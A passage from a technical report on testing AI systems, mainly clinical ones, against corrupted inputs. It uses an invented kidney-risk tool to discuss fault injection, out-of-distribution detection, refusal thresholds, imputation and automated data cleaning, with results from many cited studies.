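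| Creatinine and potassium columns swapped | Those with a creatinine of 1.5 to 9 | Usually too high |

For example, a patient might have a slightly raised creatinine of 1.6 and a potassium of 4.6. After a swap, the tool receives a creatinine of 4.6 and a potassium of 1.6. Both values pass the range check, and the tool raises an alarm. Most healthy patients have a creatinine below 1.5, so their swapped records fail the check because the potassium value is too low.

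An average change in score would hide these effects. If swapped columns raised the score by 30 points and the other two faults lowered it by 25 and 5, the average change would be zero. The team should therefore count missed patients and false alarms separately for each fault.

Deleting creatinine values at random could understate the harm from missing data. Real gaps may be more common among emergency patients whose blood results have not arrived, and these patients are also more likely to be seriously ill. A better test copies the pattern of gaps in the hospital's own records.

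### Text and agents' tool results

Damaged text can lower accuracy more than a damaged image. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) tested medical models that read both, using six kinds of image artefact and five kinds of text noise. In one comparison on MRI scans, motion artefacts lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while noise in the sentences of the question lowered it by 9.8. In a comparison on X-rays, noise in individual characters lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, while artefacts from patient movement raised it by 0.7. These results come from individual models, so they are a reason to test text noise but don't show that it is always worse.

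The effect also depends on which part of the prompt is damaged. A prompt usually contains instructions as well as a question, and an error in the instructions can change how the model behaves. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) replaces words with synonyms or corrupts random characters while leaving the image intact. In some versions, it protects the instruction that allows the model to decline to answer, which separates the effect of damaging that instruction from the effect of damaging the question. Without this separation, a tester might conclude that the model can no longer interpret the question when the damage has only removed the instruction that allows it to decline.

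A single corrupted character can also matter more than many typing errors. If a system decodes a clinical note with the wrong character encoding and drops the "µ" from "88 µmol/L", the stated creatinine level becomes a million times too high. Testers should therefore corrupt numbers, units and negations as well as random characters.

Language-model agents can also receive faulty text from other software, in what are known as tool results. A result may break off halfway, contain an error page instead of data, or use unexpected field names. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines a related problem with information from medical image files. Vision-language models had to judge whether two versions of a CT scan were fit for use. The researchers removed or shifted slices in copies of 60 pairs, which gave 240 cases including the intact pairs. They varied how they presented the images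 and whether the model also received a summary of the file's header, sometimes with a warning that the summary might be wrong. The models' decisions changed with the presentation. The researchers also used a simple image-comparison program to check whether the defects were visible at all, because a model would not be at fault for missing an invisible one.

The same kind of comparison works for an agent. In an invented example, an assistant looks up a patient's creatinine, and the laboratory system returns a truncated reply, "3." instead of "3.96". The tester runs the same 100 tasks twice, once with the full reply and once with the truncated one.

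| Outcome | Full reply | Truncated reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, possibly after a second request | 90 | 70 |
| Reports that the result is unavailable | 6 | 12 |
| States a wrong value | 4 | 18 |

Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, but the rise in wrong values from 4 to 18 matters more because a doctor might act on a wrong value. The tester should repeat every task several times under both conditions, as with deep-research systems, to separate the effect of the damage from chance variation.

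### The same file, prepared differently

An AI system can also give wrong answers on an undamaged file if the file is prepared differently in deployment than it was in training. Software has to reconstruct an image's pixels from a JPEG file, which does not store them directly. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that some libraries do this with a faster approximation, so the same file yields slightly different pixels. The study tested four decoders and 11 resizing methods, along with other differences such as lower numerical precision. The largest drop in accuracy was 9.97% for classifying images and 10.67% for detecting objects. These maxima cover every kind of mismatch, so they do not measure the effect of a different decoder alone. Standard methods for making models robust, such as training on altered images, helped little.

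Software libraries resize images differently. Shrinking an image means merging several pixels into one. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) found that Pillow, PyTorch and JAX do this by widening the filter that calculates each new pixel, whereas scikit-image blurs the image first. In the paper's tests, the way an image was resized could change the classifier's answer. The tests did not compare those answers with correct labels, so they do not show how much this reduces accuracy.

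One image library may read a file that another rejects. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) removed 276 WhatsApp images from a speed test because not every decoder accepted them. A file that loads during development can therefore fail in use if the decoder is different.

The largest loss came from resizing images without keeping their proportions. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, applied a model trained on hospital ultrasound images to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The model's average error on hospital images was 2.3 mm. The model takes wide images, but those from the probe were tall. Stretching them to fit squashed the head more than twofold in one direction and produced an average error of 49.5 mm, for heads with an average circumference of 312 mm. Keeping the proportions and zooming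 in on the head reduced the error to 16.1 mm.

Some of the remaining error came from the reference measurements, which a sonographer made on a different machine. The model's error was 10.5 mm when compared with a person's tracing of the same handheld image. The study analysed only 18 cases, after excluding ten whose hospital record did not match the image. Benchmark developers need to check reference answers as carefully as inputs.

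Some vision-language models divide an image into tiles and choose the number of tiles from its size, so even one extra pixel can change everything the model receives. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) tests this with pairs of images that differ by one pixel in height or width. The extra pixel changes the tiling in half of the pairs but not in the other half, which serve as controls. The researchers count how often the answer switches between right and wrong in each group, and the difference shows how much instability the tiling adds.

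Resizing can also make a corruption test meaningless. If testers apply a 3-pixel blur to an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide and the model shrinks the image to 240 pixels, the blur shrinks to 0.36 pixels and has almost no effect. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that blur and noise had a clear effect only when applied at the model's input size, and it recommends stating severity in pixels at that size. Testers who want to simulate a faulty camera should still damage the original image, but report how much of the damage remains after resizing.

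A team can check for mismatches without labels by running the same few hundred files through the training software and the deployed software, then comparing first the pixel values and then the model's answers.

### What averages leave out

Saxena and colleagues' results show how misleading an average can be. They express each loss as a share of the accuracy a model gains from having the image. Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the 869 questions correctly with clean images and 40.0% without images, a gain of 48.4 percentage points. Its average loss was 4.4% of this gain, or about 2 points, but the worst corruption lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points. InternVL3.5-4B lost more on average, about 3.5 points, but less in its worst case, 30.5 points. Which model is better therefore depends on how often the worst corruption occurs in use.

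The fault class with the lowest accuracy can also be the one most relevant to damaged files. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested a small image classifier, DeiT-S, on 12 corruptions at the highest severity. Accuracy averaged 42.2% but was only 15.5% for bit errors, where some of the ones and zeros that make up the image have flipped. The mCE would give this class the same weight as the others, however often it occurs in use. A team should report results for every fault class and use the frequencies from its own deployment in the risk sum.

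An average over patients can hide a subgroup's larger loss in the same way. Suppose noisy creatinine values lower the kidney tool's accuracy by 1 percentage point for 90% of patients and by 21 points for the 10% who are over 85. The overall loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 points, which may look acceptable.

Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers group the predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if half of the predictions have 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 55% of them are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points. Damage can cause confident mistakes, or silent failures. If these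 lower the accuracy of the first half to 60% while its confidence stays at 90%, the ECE rises to 17.5 points.

*COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that outline camouflaged objects, using eight corruptions at five severities, and found that the best model depends on which of these measures a team uses. SINet-v2 drew the most accurate outlines on corrupted images, with an overlap score of 0.644 out of 1, against 0.632 for RobustCODLite. But RobustCODLite had the lowest calibration error and lost less of its performance on clean images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models could keep the right answer while giving it less probability, and that accuracy could appear to rise despite broader deterioration on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

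The results should also include latency, the time a system takes to respond. If the kidney tool answers 99 records in 0.2 seconds each but retries one damaged record for a minute, the average is only 0.8 seconds. The slowest response is the one that affects care, so the team should report it and the share of records that exceed the time limit.

### Do artificial corruptions predict real ones?

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce and repeat, but they are useful only if they resemble real damage. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored each model on artificially corrupted images at severity 3 and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation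 of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real conditions it represents. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy for comparing models, but acknowledge the weak results for fog and night. A correlation shows whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but not how much accuracy they lose. If every model lost 5 points on artificial snow and 30 on real snow, the correlation would still be perfect. Artificial tests can therefore help a team choose between models, but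 they cannot supply failure rates for a risk calculation unless the team has checked them against real data.

Real damage to inputs can reduce performance slightly or severely. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, a 2024 tuberculosis study, compared digital chest X-rays with smartphone photographs of the same X-rays on film. The AUC fell only from 95.09% to 93.67%. Lin and colleagues took screenshots of their wrist X-rays in ordinary viewing software, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to between 78.1% and 86.3%, depending on the viewer and the resolution. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs with real artefacts, the accuracy of one medical model, MedGemma, fell by 41%.

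The tuberculosis study's design is worth copying because each patient supplied both a clean and a degraded image. A hospital can build a similar set by matching each faulty input in its logs to a corrected original. With even a few dozen pairs per fault class, it can tell whether the artificial version of the fault is far too mild or too harsh.

### Maintenance of the testing tools

Teams often run these tests with open-source tools, many of which are no longer actively developed. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* examined 28 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. On January 21, 2026, five were active, one was archived (made read-only by its owner), and 22 were inactive, meaning that nobody had changed their main code in the previous 180 days. By the study's estimates, a tool has a 92% chance of still being active after one year and a 30% chance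 after five, and the median time before a tool becomes inactive is 40.6 months.

A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is maintained. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars (users' bookmarks), the most of the 28 tools, but was inactive. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was popular and active. An inactive tool may still work, because finished software needs few changes, but it becomes riskier to use as the libraries it depends on change.

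The choice of tools for testing damaged inputs is even narrower than these figures suggest, because most of the 28 deal only with adversarial attacks. The search may have missed tools for testing ordinary corruption, since it covered only Python tools and many of the search terms concerned attacks.

The study recommends recording a tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the library versions it supports, so that others can judge and repeat the test. A team that relies on an inactive tool should also keep a working copy of it with all the required libraries. Before each use, the team can rerun a small test with a known result to confirm that the tool still damages inputs in the same way.

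## Can a system recognise a bad input and refuse it?

A system that recognises a damaged input can refuse it instead of giving a worse answer. Systems almost always recognise an input that breaks a written rule. They are much less reliable when the input is only unusual, and a wrong value that looks ordinary can pass every check.

The table lists possible checks for the kidney tool in the order a record would meet them.

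| Check | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | "pending" in the creatinine field | Creatinine of 12 typed for 1.2 |
| Range and unit | Creatinine of 88 | Creatinine of 0.35 in mmol/L, if the record has no unit field |
| Consistency | Creatinine that falls from 3.8 to 0.35 overnight | The same error in a new patient's first result |
| Data-quality score | A laboratory that sends every result in the wrong unit | One mistyped value in a clean batch |
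| Out-of-distribution detection | A very unusual combination of values | Creatinine of 1.2 typed for 2.1 |
| The model's own uncertainty | A record on which copies of the model disagree | A confident wrong score |

### Rules for format, range and unit

A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of each. Developers can write the schema and the range rules directly from the input specification. If the specification is right, the rules will rarely reject a good record. They can also cover units if the record has a unit field.

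Rules that software infers from past data are less dependable. Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation, two widely used tools, can suggest rules from a sample of records. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) reports that these suggestions are often too strict, which causes false alarms, or too loose, which lets errors through. In its fictitious example, a travel company's generated rules reject a batch of bookings because of a rare but valid guest category, and miss a hidden requirement that every completed booking has an email address. Rules inferred from a quiet month on a ward could likewise reject a creatinine of 14 because no patient that month was so ill.

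PrismaDV uses language models to read the code that will process the data and work out what that code assumes. On 60 tasks, it beat other tools by more than 26 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

### Comparison with other values

A delta check compares a patient's test result with their previous one. If creatinine was 3.8 mg/dL yesterday and is 0.35 today, something is probably wrong, because only dialysis would normally lower it that fast and the specification excludes patients on dialysis. A Croatian laboratory guideline, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, lists mislabelled samples and samples diluted by intravenous fluids as the most common sample-handling errors that delta checks find.

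Limits on how much a result may change between tests are hard to set. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) sets them at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the relative difference between patients' consecutive results for 19 blood quantities. About one in ten of those pairs therefore falls outside the limits, whether or not it contains an error. Creatinine also rises quickly in the patients the kidney tool is supposed to find, so the tool should flag a large change for a person to check against the record rather than reject the result automatically.

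Values within one record can also contradict each other. *Clinlabomics*, a review of data mining in laboratories, describes an experiment by Rosenbaum that simulated blood samples labelled with another patient's name. An algorithm that used several test results together reached an AUC of 0.97 and considerably outperformed delta checks on single results.

### Data-quality scores

A data-quality score measures how clean an input or a batch is. An image's score might combine sharpness, contrast and resolution, while a table's might be the share of records that pass the earlier checks.

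Batch scores can reveal errors that are invisible in a single record. When a laboratory sends creatinine in mmol/L, only the results of patients with high creatinine pass the range check. If 90 of the first 100 results from a newly connected laboratory fail, the tool should hold back the other 10 as well.

A high score does not mean that the input is suitable. A child's X-ray can be perfectly sharp.

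### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Out-of-distribution detectors score each input by how unusual it is and reject those whose score is beyond a threshold. Most belong to one of three families.

Confidence methods use the model's output. The simplest rejects an input if the highest class probability is low. A kidney score of 3% means 97% confidence that the patient is safe, so the tool would accept the record.

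Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in terms of the features that the network computes from it. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features vary together. For the kidney tool's rescaled creatinine (c) and urine output (u), with a correlation of r in the training data, the squared distance from the average patient is:

D² = (c² − 2rcu + u²) / (1 − r²)

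The earlier patient's creatinine of 3.96 mg/dL arrived as 0.35, so c is −1.3 when it should be 5.9. If u is −1 and r is −0.5, the wrong record scores (1.69 + 1.3 + 1) / 0.75 = 5.3, and the correct one scores (34.81 − 5.9 + 1) / 0.75 = 39.9. With a threshold of 6, which about 5% of ordinary records would exceed if the data followed a bell curve, the tool would accept the wrong record and refuse the correct one. The usual version of the method measures the distance to each class's average and keeps the smallest. That would lower the correct record's score but would not necessarily raise the wrong one's.

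Density methods estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data. For example, an autoencoder compresses a record and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error marks the record as unusual.

### Results on patient records

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the study closest to the kidney tool. It tested 7 density methods and 17 detectors that work on a trained classifier, using two public collections of intensive-care records. One experiment multiplied a single value in each record by 10, 100 or 1,000, which resembles a unit error. The table shows the AUC in percent for three detectors on one of the collections, where guessing scores 50.

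| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest class probability) | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 68.5 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| Density (autoencoder) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

The confidence method did worse than guessing, and it got worse as the errors grew, because the network assigned higher confidence to records further from its training data. A transformer, a different type of network, reduced this problem but still scored only 50.9 for tenfold errors. The kidney tool's unit error could be harder to detect than any of these because it divides creatinine by 11.3, which moves a sick patient's value towards the healthy range.

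The detectors were also tested on recognising patients aged 70 or under when the training data contained only older patients. Their AUCs were close to 50, about what guessing would give. This is not necessarily a failure, because a model may work well for a group it has not seen, and refusing everyone in that group would then do more harm than good.

### Results on medical images

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether a medical image is unlike its training data, either. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue samples, operations and brain scans. When a model that identified surgical instruments labelled one a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments operating on pigs. For images moderately unlike the training data, the method that relies on the model's highest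 class probability had an average AUC of 53%. The best detector reached 96%, but it needed examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and it did much worse when the type of cell changed but the scanner stayed the same.

Standard detectors can miss small changes in scanner settings. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict cancer patients' survival from CT scans made with one scanner setting, then tested them on scans made with another. Accuracy generally fell, though only modestly for overall survival. Four standard detectors had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. But the scan files record these settings, so a rule such as "accept only 2 mm slices" would have separated the two groups perfectly.

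Detection can also depend on irrelevant details. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors, including on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. Most detectors found red ink, which resembles a lesion, more easily than black, green or purple ink. Yet the colours they tended to miss also lowered the classifier's accuracy, black by 9 percentage points and purple by 20.

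Some results are much better. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.960 for separating unsuitable tissue slides from suitable ones. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that grossly wrong images, such as a chest X-ray sent to an eye-screening tool, may also be fairly easy to filter out. But a good result on one task does not show that a detector will work on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector changed with the type of image.

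Detectors can also be too sensitive to harmless changes. In a test on everyday images, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) required detectors to accept familiar objects in an unfamiliar style and reject unfamiliar objects. Existing detectors had AUCs between 49.8% and 69.0%, and the paper's own method reached about 80%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring formulas cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.537 for telling the dogs from the trained classes, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. This is a convincing warning against relying on a detector to catch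 everything, but it does not rule out using one for a specific fault, such as a value 1,000 times too large, if tests show that it works.

### The model's own uncertainty

The last check examines the answer more than the input. Developers can train several copies of a model and withhold the answer when the copies disagree. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a hospital model that outlines the liver in CT scans. Doctors judged the outlines to be failures in 13 of 400 scans. A measure of agreement between five copies' outlines flagged all 13. Three methods based on the model's output probabilities flagged between 2 and 7.

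The method caught all 13 failures in the study, but it could still miss others. The study gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the detection rate because it resampled data that contained no misses. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. As in differential testing, copies that learned from the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

Vision-language models can give confident answers even when they receive no image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models described medical images, including signs of disease, when none had been provided. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The share of answers with no basis in the image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, and the models also declined some valid images. A schema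 check can catch a missing image before the request reaches the model, with almost no overhead.

### Why most rejected inputs are good

Because bad inputs are rare, even an accurate detector can reject more good inputs than bad ones. If 1% of 10,000 records are bad, a detector that catches 95% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate will reject 95 bad records and 495 good ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
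|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good records | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 rejected records (16%) are bad. The same effect appears in real data from Bennett and colleagues' liver study, where the best method wrongly flagged about 12% of the 387 good outlines, or roughly 46. Only 13 of its approximately 59 flags were correct.

The detector is more useful where faults are common. If 20% of the records from a newly connected laboratory are bad, 83% of those the detector rejects will be bad. A hospital could therefore apply a strict threshold to new data sources and a looser one to established sources.

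### The cost of refusal

Refusals cause delay. At three minutes per check, the 590 rejections would take almost 30 hours, about 25 of them spent on good records. Staff who see five false alarms for every real one may also start to approve records without checking them (alarm fatigue). Bad records would then get through even though the detector had flagged them.

Refusals also affect some hospitals and patients more than others. When Bennett and colleagues applied the best method to scans from 69 other sites, the false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 23%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in the training data, so a rule that withholds uncertain predictions affects those groups most. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that refusing uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even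 if it improves overall accuracy. A hospital should therefore compare refusal rates, and error rates among accepted records, across sites and patient groups.

### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, testers can plot the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted. They run the system on a realistic mix of good and bad records with known answers, then sort the records from least to most suspicious. For each possible threshold, they count the accepted records and the wrong answers among them. The figures below, for 1,000 records, are invented.

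| Records accepted | Wrong scores among them | Error rate | Wrong scores among the newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (100%) | 60 | 6.0% | – |
| 950 (95%) | 38 | 4.0% | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| 900 (90%) | 27 | 3.0% | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| 800 (80%) | 20 | 2.5% | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| 600 (60%) | 12 | 2.0% | 8 of 200 (4%) |

The first and third columns give the points of the curve, and the last shows when to stop refusing more records. If the hospital considers a wrong score ten times as harmful as a refusal, refusing a group of records is worthwhile when more than 10% of their scores would be wrong. The tool should therefore accept 90% of records. Accepting only 80% would mean refusing another 100 records to prevent 7 wrong scores.

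If the curve is nearly flat, the detector is not separating wrong answers from right ones, and no threshold will help. The 12 wrong scores that remain at 60% are those the detector ranked as least suspicious, so they are likely to include silent failures such as the unit error.

Bennett and colleagues chose their thresholds by maximising the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This method is simple but ignores how rare failures are and how serious each kind of mistake is. They set the thresholds on a separate group of 400 patients, which avoids inflated results. They also warn that a threshold may stop working well when developers update the model, and that finding enough new failures to reset the threshold takes a lot of work.

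### A survey of practitioners

Many practitioners do not regard input validation as essential. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed software engineers, data scientists and researchers about robustness. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished the survey and 30 met the criteria. The team recruited them through personal contacts, online platforms and referrals, so the percentages do not represent the profession.

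Nineteen participants chose silent failure, the most common problem in deployed systems, and 17 chose out-of-distribution data. Only 4 chose input validation, although 6 complained in answer to another question that machine-learning packages do not check whether inputs are valid. When asked whether the software around a model needs input validation, 43% agreed and 57% strongly disagreed. Abdelkader and colleagues suggest that some participants may work with data that other software has already checked.

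The participants then saw an example of ML-On-Rails, the team's proposed set of safeguards, and 70% agreed that its input validation was effective. Abdelkader and colleagues interpret this as a change of opinion, but the questions differed, and a person can consider a check effective without thinking it essential. The participants also judged an illustration rather than test results. For instance, 80% approved of the out-of-distribution detection, which relies on the highest class probability. That method did worse than guessing on the altered intensive-care records.

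The main complaint about the input validation was that its error messages were too generic. Several participants wanted specific error codes and advice on how to fix the problem, instead of a single message for many different faults. For the kidney tool, "Invalid input" would not tell a nurse what to correct, whereas "Creatinine 88 is above the limit of 20 mg/dL: check the unit and decimal point" would. For suspected attacks, some participants wanted a generic message for the user and the details in an internal log, so that attackers could not learn how the detector works.

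## Is a corrected input safe to use?

A corrected input is usually safe if the correction only puts existing information into the right form, for example by converting a value from a known unit. Replacing lost information with a guess is much riskier. Developers have good reasons to repair bad inputs, because refusing them takes up staff time and delays care. But a repaired input no longer looks faulty, so later checks will accept it and the people who read the score will assume the input is genuine.

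### Three types of correction

| Type | Example in the kidney tool | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Converting "350 µmol/L" to 3.96 mg/dL | Nothing, if the unit is right |
| Constrained | Rounding 1.24 to 1.2, or clipping 21 to the limit of 20 | A limited amount of detail |
| Inferred | Filling in a missing creatinine, removing noise, completing a broken message | Nothing further, but it adds a guess |

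A reversible correction gives every input its own output, so software can undo it. Multiplying 3.96 by 88.4 gives back 350.

Rounding to one decimal place moves a creatinine value by at most 0.05 mg/dL, but this can matter near a threshold. Results of 1.24 and 1.46 differ by 0.22, but after rounding to 1.2 and 1.5 they differ by 0.3, which meets the KDIGO definition of kidney injury. Clipping, which moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, can do more damage. If the upper limit is 20 mg/dL, changing 21 to 20 is harmless because both values mean severe kidney failure. But a healthy patient's result of 88, recorded in µmol/L, would also become 20, and the tool would raise a false alarm.

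Inferred corrections use other data or a model to supply what the input lacks. They cause most of the problems described in this section.

### A creatinine value without a unit

An unlabelled creatinine of 88, as in the earlier range-check example, is probably a healthy result in µmol/L, although it could be 8.8 mg/dL with a lost decimal point. An unlabelled 15 would mean severe kidney failure in mg/dL, but in µmol/L it would equal 0.17 mg/dL, which is lower than in almost any adult. A rule that divides every value above 10 by 88.4 would turn a result of 15 mg/dL, which is an emergency, into a very low creatinine. Repeating the range check after the conversion would catch the 0.17, because the lower limit is 0.2, but it would miss an 18, which becomes 0.20.

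The team can compare the possible explanations by multiplying the frequency of each fault by the share of patients who have the corresponding true value. The figures are invented.

| Value received | Explanation | Frequency of the fault | Patients with this true value | Cases per million records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1.0 mg/dL, sent in µmol/L | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 100 | 40 |
| 88 | 8.8 mg/dL with a lost decimal point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
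| 15 | 15 mg/dL, correct | No fault | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 15 | 1.5 mg/dL with a lost decimal point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.17 mg/dL, sent in µmol/L | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

Converting the 88 would be right about 4,000 times for every time it hid a case of kidney failure, but converting the 15 would almost always be wrong.

These odds hold only for the fault rates in the table. If a faulty interface dropped the decimal point from every result, the second row would rise to 100 cases per million, and 8.8 would become the more likely reading of 88. A rule that works at one laboratory can therefore be dangerous at another. A unit field in every message would remove the need to guess.

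### Why a repair cannot recover lost information

Information theory limits what any repair can achieve. Let X be the true value, Y the damaged record and Z a repaired record that software computes from Y. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The repaired record cannot reveal more about the patient than the damaged one did. The software may have learned from millions of other patients, but that tells it only what is typical of people with similar records.

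Suppose 100 patients have the same age, potassium and urine output, and all their creatinine results are missing. The true value is 1.0 for 95 of them and 6.0 for the other five. Software that fills in missing values to minimise the squared error will give every patient the average, 1.25, so the five with failing kidneys will look almost healthy. Better software can't tell them apart, because their records are identical.

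The same limit applies to images. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, study methods that reconstruct an image from incomplete or noisy measurements. Suppose two patients, one with a small lesion and one without, produce nearly the same scanner measurements. A method will tend to show the lesion in both images or neither, so one of the images is likely to be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods whose images are realistic and consistent with the measurements. They also derive an upper bound on the size of the false details such methods can add. Developers can estimate this bound without knowing the true image.

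A correction can still improve accuracy when the information is present in a form the model cannot use. The kidney model would misread a creatinine of 350 µmol/L, but it can use the same result converted to 3.96 mg/dL.

### Filling in missing values

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. How well it works depends mostly on whether the model was trained on data imputed the same way.

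*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan et al., 2021) proves that almost any imputation can lead to the best possible predictions if a sufficiently flexible model learns from the imputed data and has enough of it. The model can learn to recognise the filled-in values. For example, if software replaces every missing creatinine with 1.0374, a number that laboratories never report, the model can treat it as a code for "not measured".

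Adding even a perfect imputation to a model built for complete data generally gives worse predictions. Take the 100 patients again, and suppose the kidney model correctly gives a risk of 5% at a creatinine of 1.0 and 80% at 6.0. For a patient whose creatinine is unknown, the right answer is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.75%. But the model receives 1.25 and might return 6%. The error arises because risk does not rise in a straight line with creatinine. With one missing value, Le Morvan and colleagues show that the gap lies between these two limits:

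½ × (smallest curvature) × (variance) and ½ × (largest curvature) × (variance)

The curvature is how sharply the model's response bends, and the variance is how uncertain the missing value is given the other fields. The gap is therefore small if the response is nearly straight or the other fields almost determine the missing value.

More accurate imputation typically improves predictions only slightly. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) removed 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets. They combined four imputation methods with three types of model and measured the accuracy of both the imputed values and the predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model, replacing the worst imputation method with the best when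 50% of the values were missing would add only about 0.0075 to the R² of the predictions.

Adding a missing-value indicator, an input that marks which values are missing, generally improved the model's predictions, even though the gaps were random. In another experiment, the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as often happens in real records. In that experiment, better imputation without an indicator made the two stronger models slightly worse on average. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the model can detect a missing value when it is replaced by a constant such as the average, whereas a realistic estimate hides the gap.

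An indicator can become unreliable when the reasons for missing values change. If doctors order a creatinine test only when they are worried, a missing result suggests a healthy patient. Once the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, a missing result may mean only that the laboratory is slow. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* uses synthetic data to show that a model with an indicator performs well only if values go missing for the same reasons in use as in development. It adds that doctors may change what they measure once they can see which values a model uses.

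Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated 864 combinations of conditions for a clinical prediction model with one partly missing input. Missing indicators, which flag that a value is absent, improved the model in some cases but harmed it when the gaps depended on the patient's outcome. The study also found that if the tool has to fill gaps at the bedside, where the outcome is still unknown, it is better to leave the outcome out when filling gaps in the training data. This conflicts with standard statistical advice, which is to include it.

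Developers often neglect this last stage. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of 51 studies on predicting cardiovascular risk in people with type 2 diabetes, found that missing data received more attention during development than during external validation and use.

### Automated cleaning and fairness

Automated cleaning can make a model less accurate or less fair to some groups, even when each step looks reasonable. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) trained and tested 26,400 models on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared models that used cleaned data with those that used the original data. One of their fairness measures was equal opportunity, the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies. The table shows how often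 cleaning made a statistically significant difference for groups defined by sex, race or age.

| What the software repaired | Accuracy worse | Accuracy better | Equal opportunity worse | Equal opportunity better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 13.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| Outliers | 47.6% | 22.2% | 48.7% | 3.7% |
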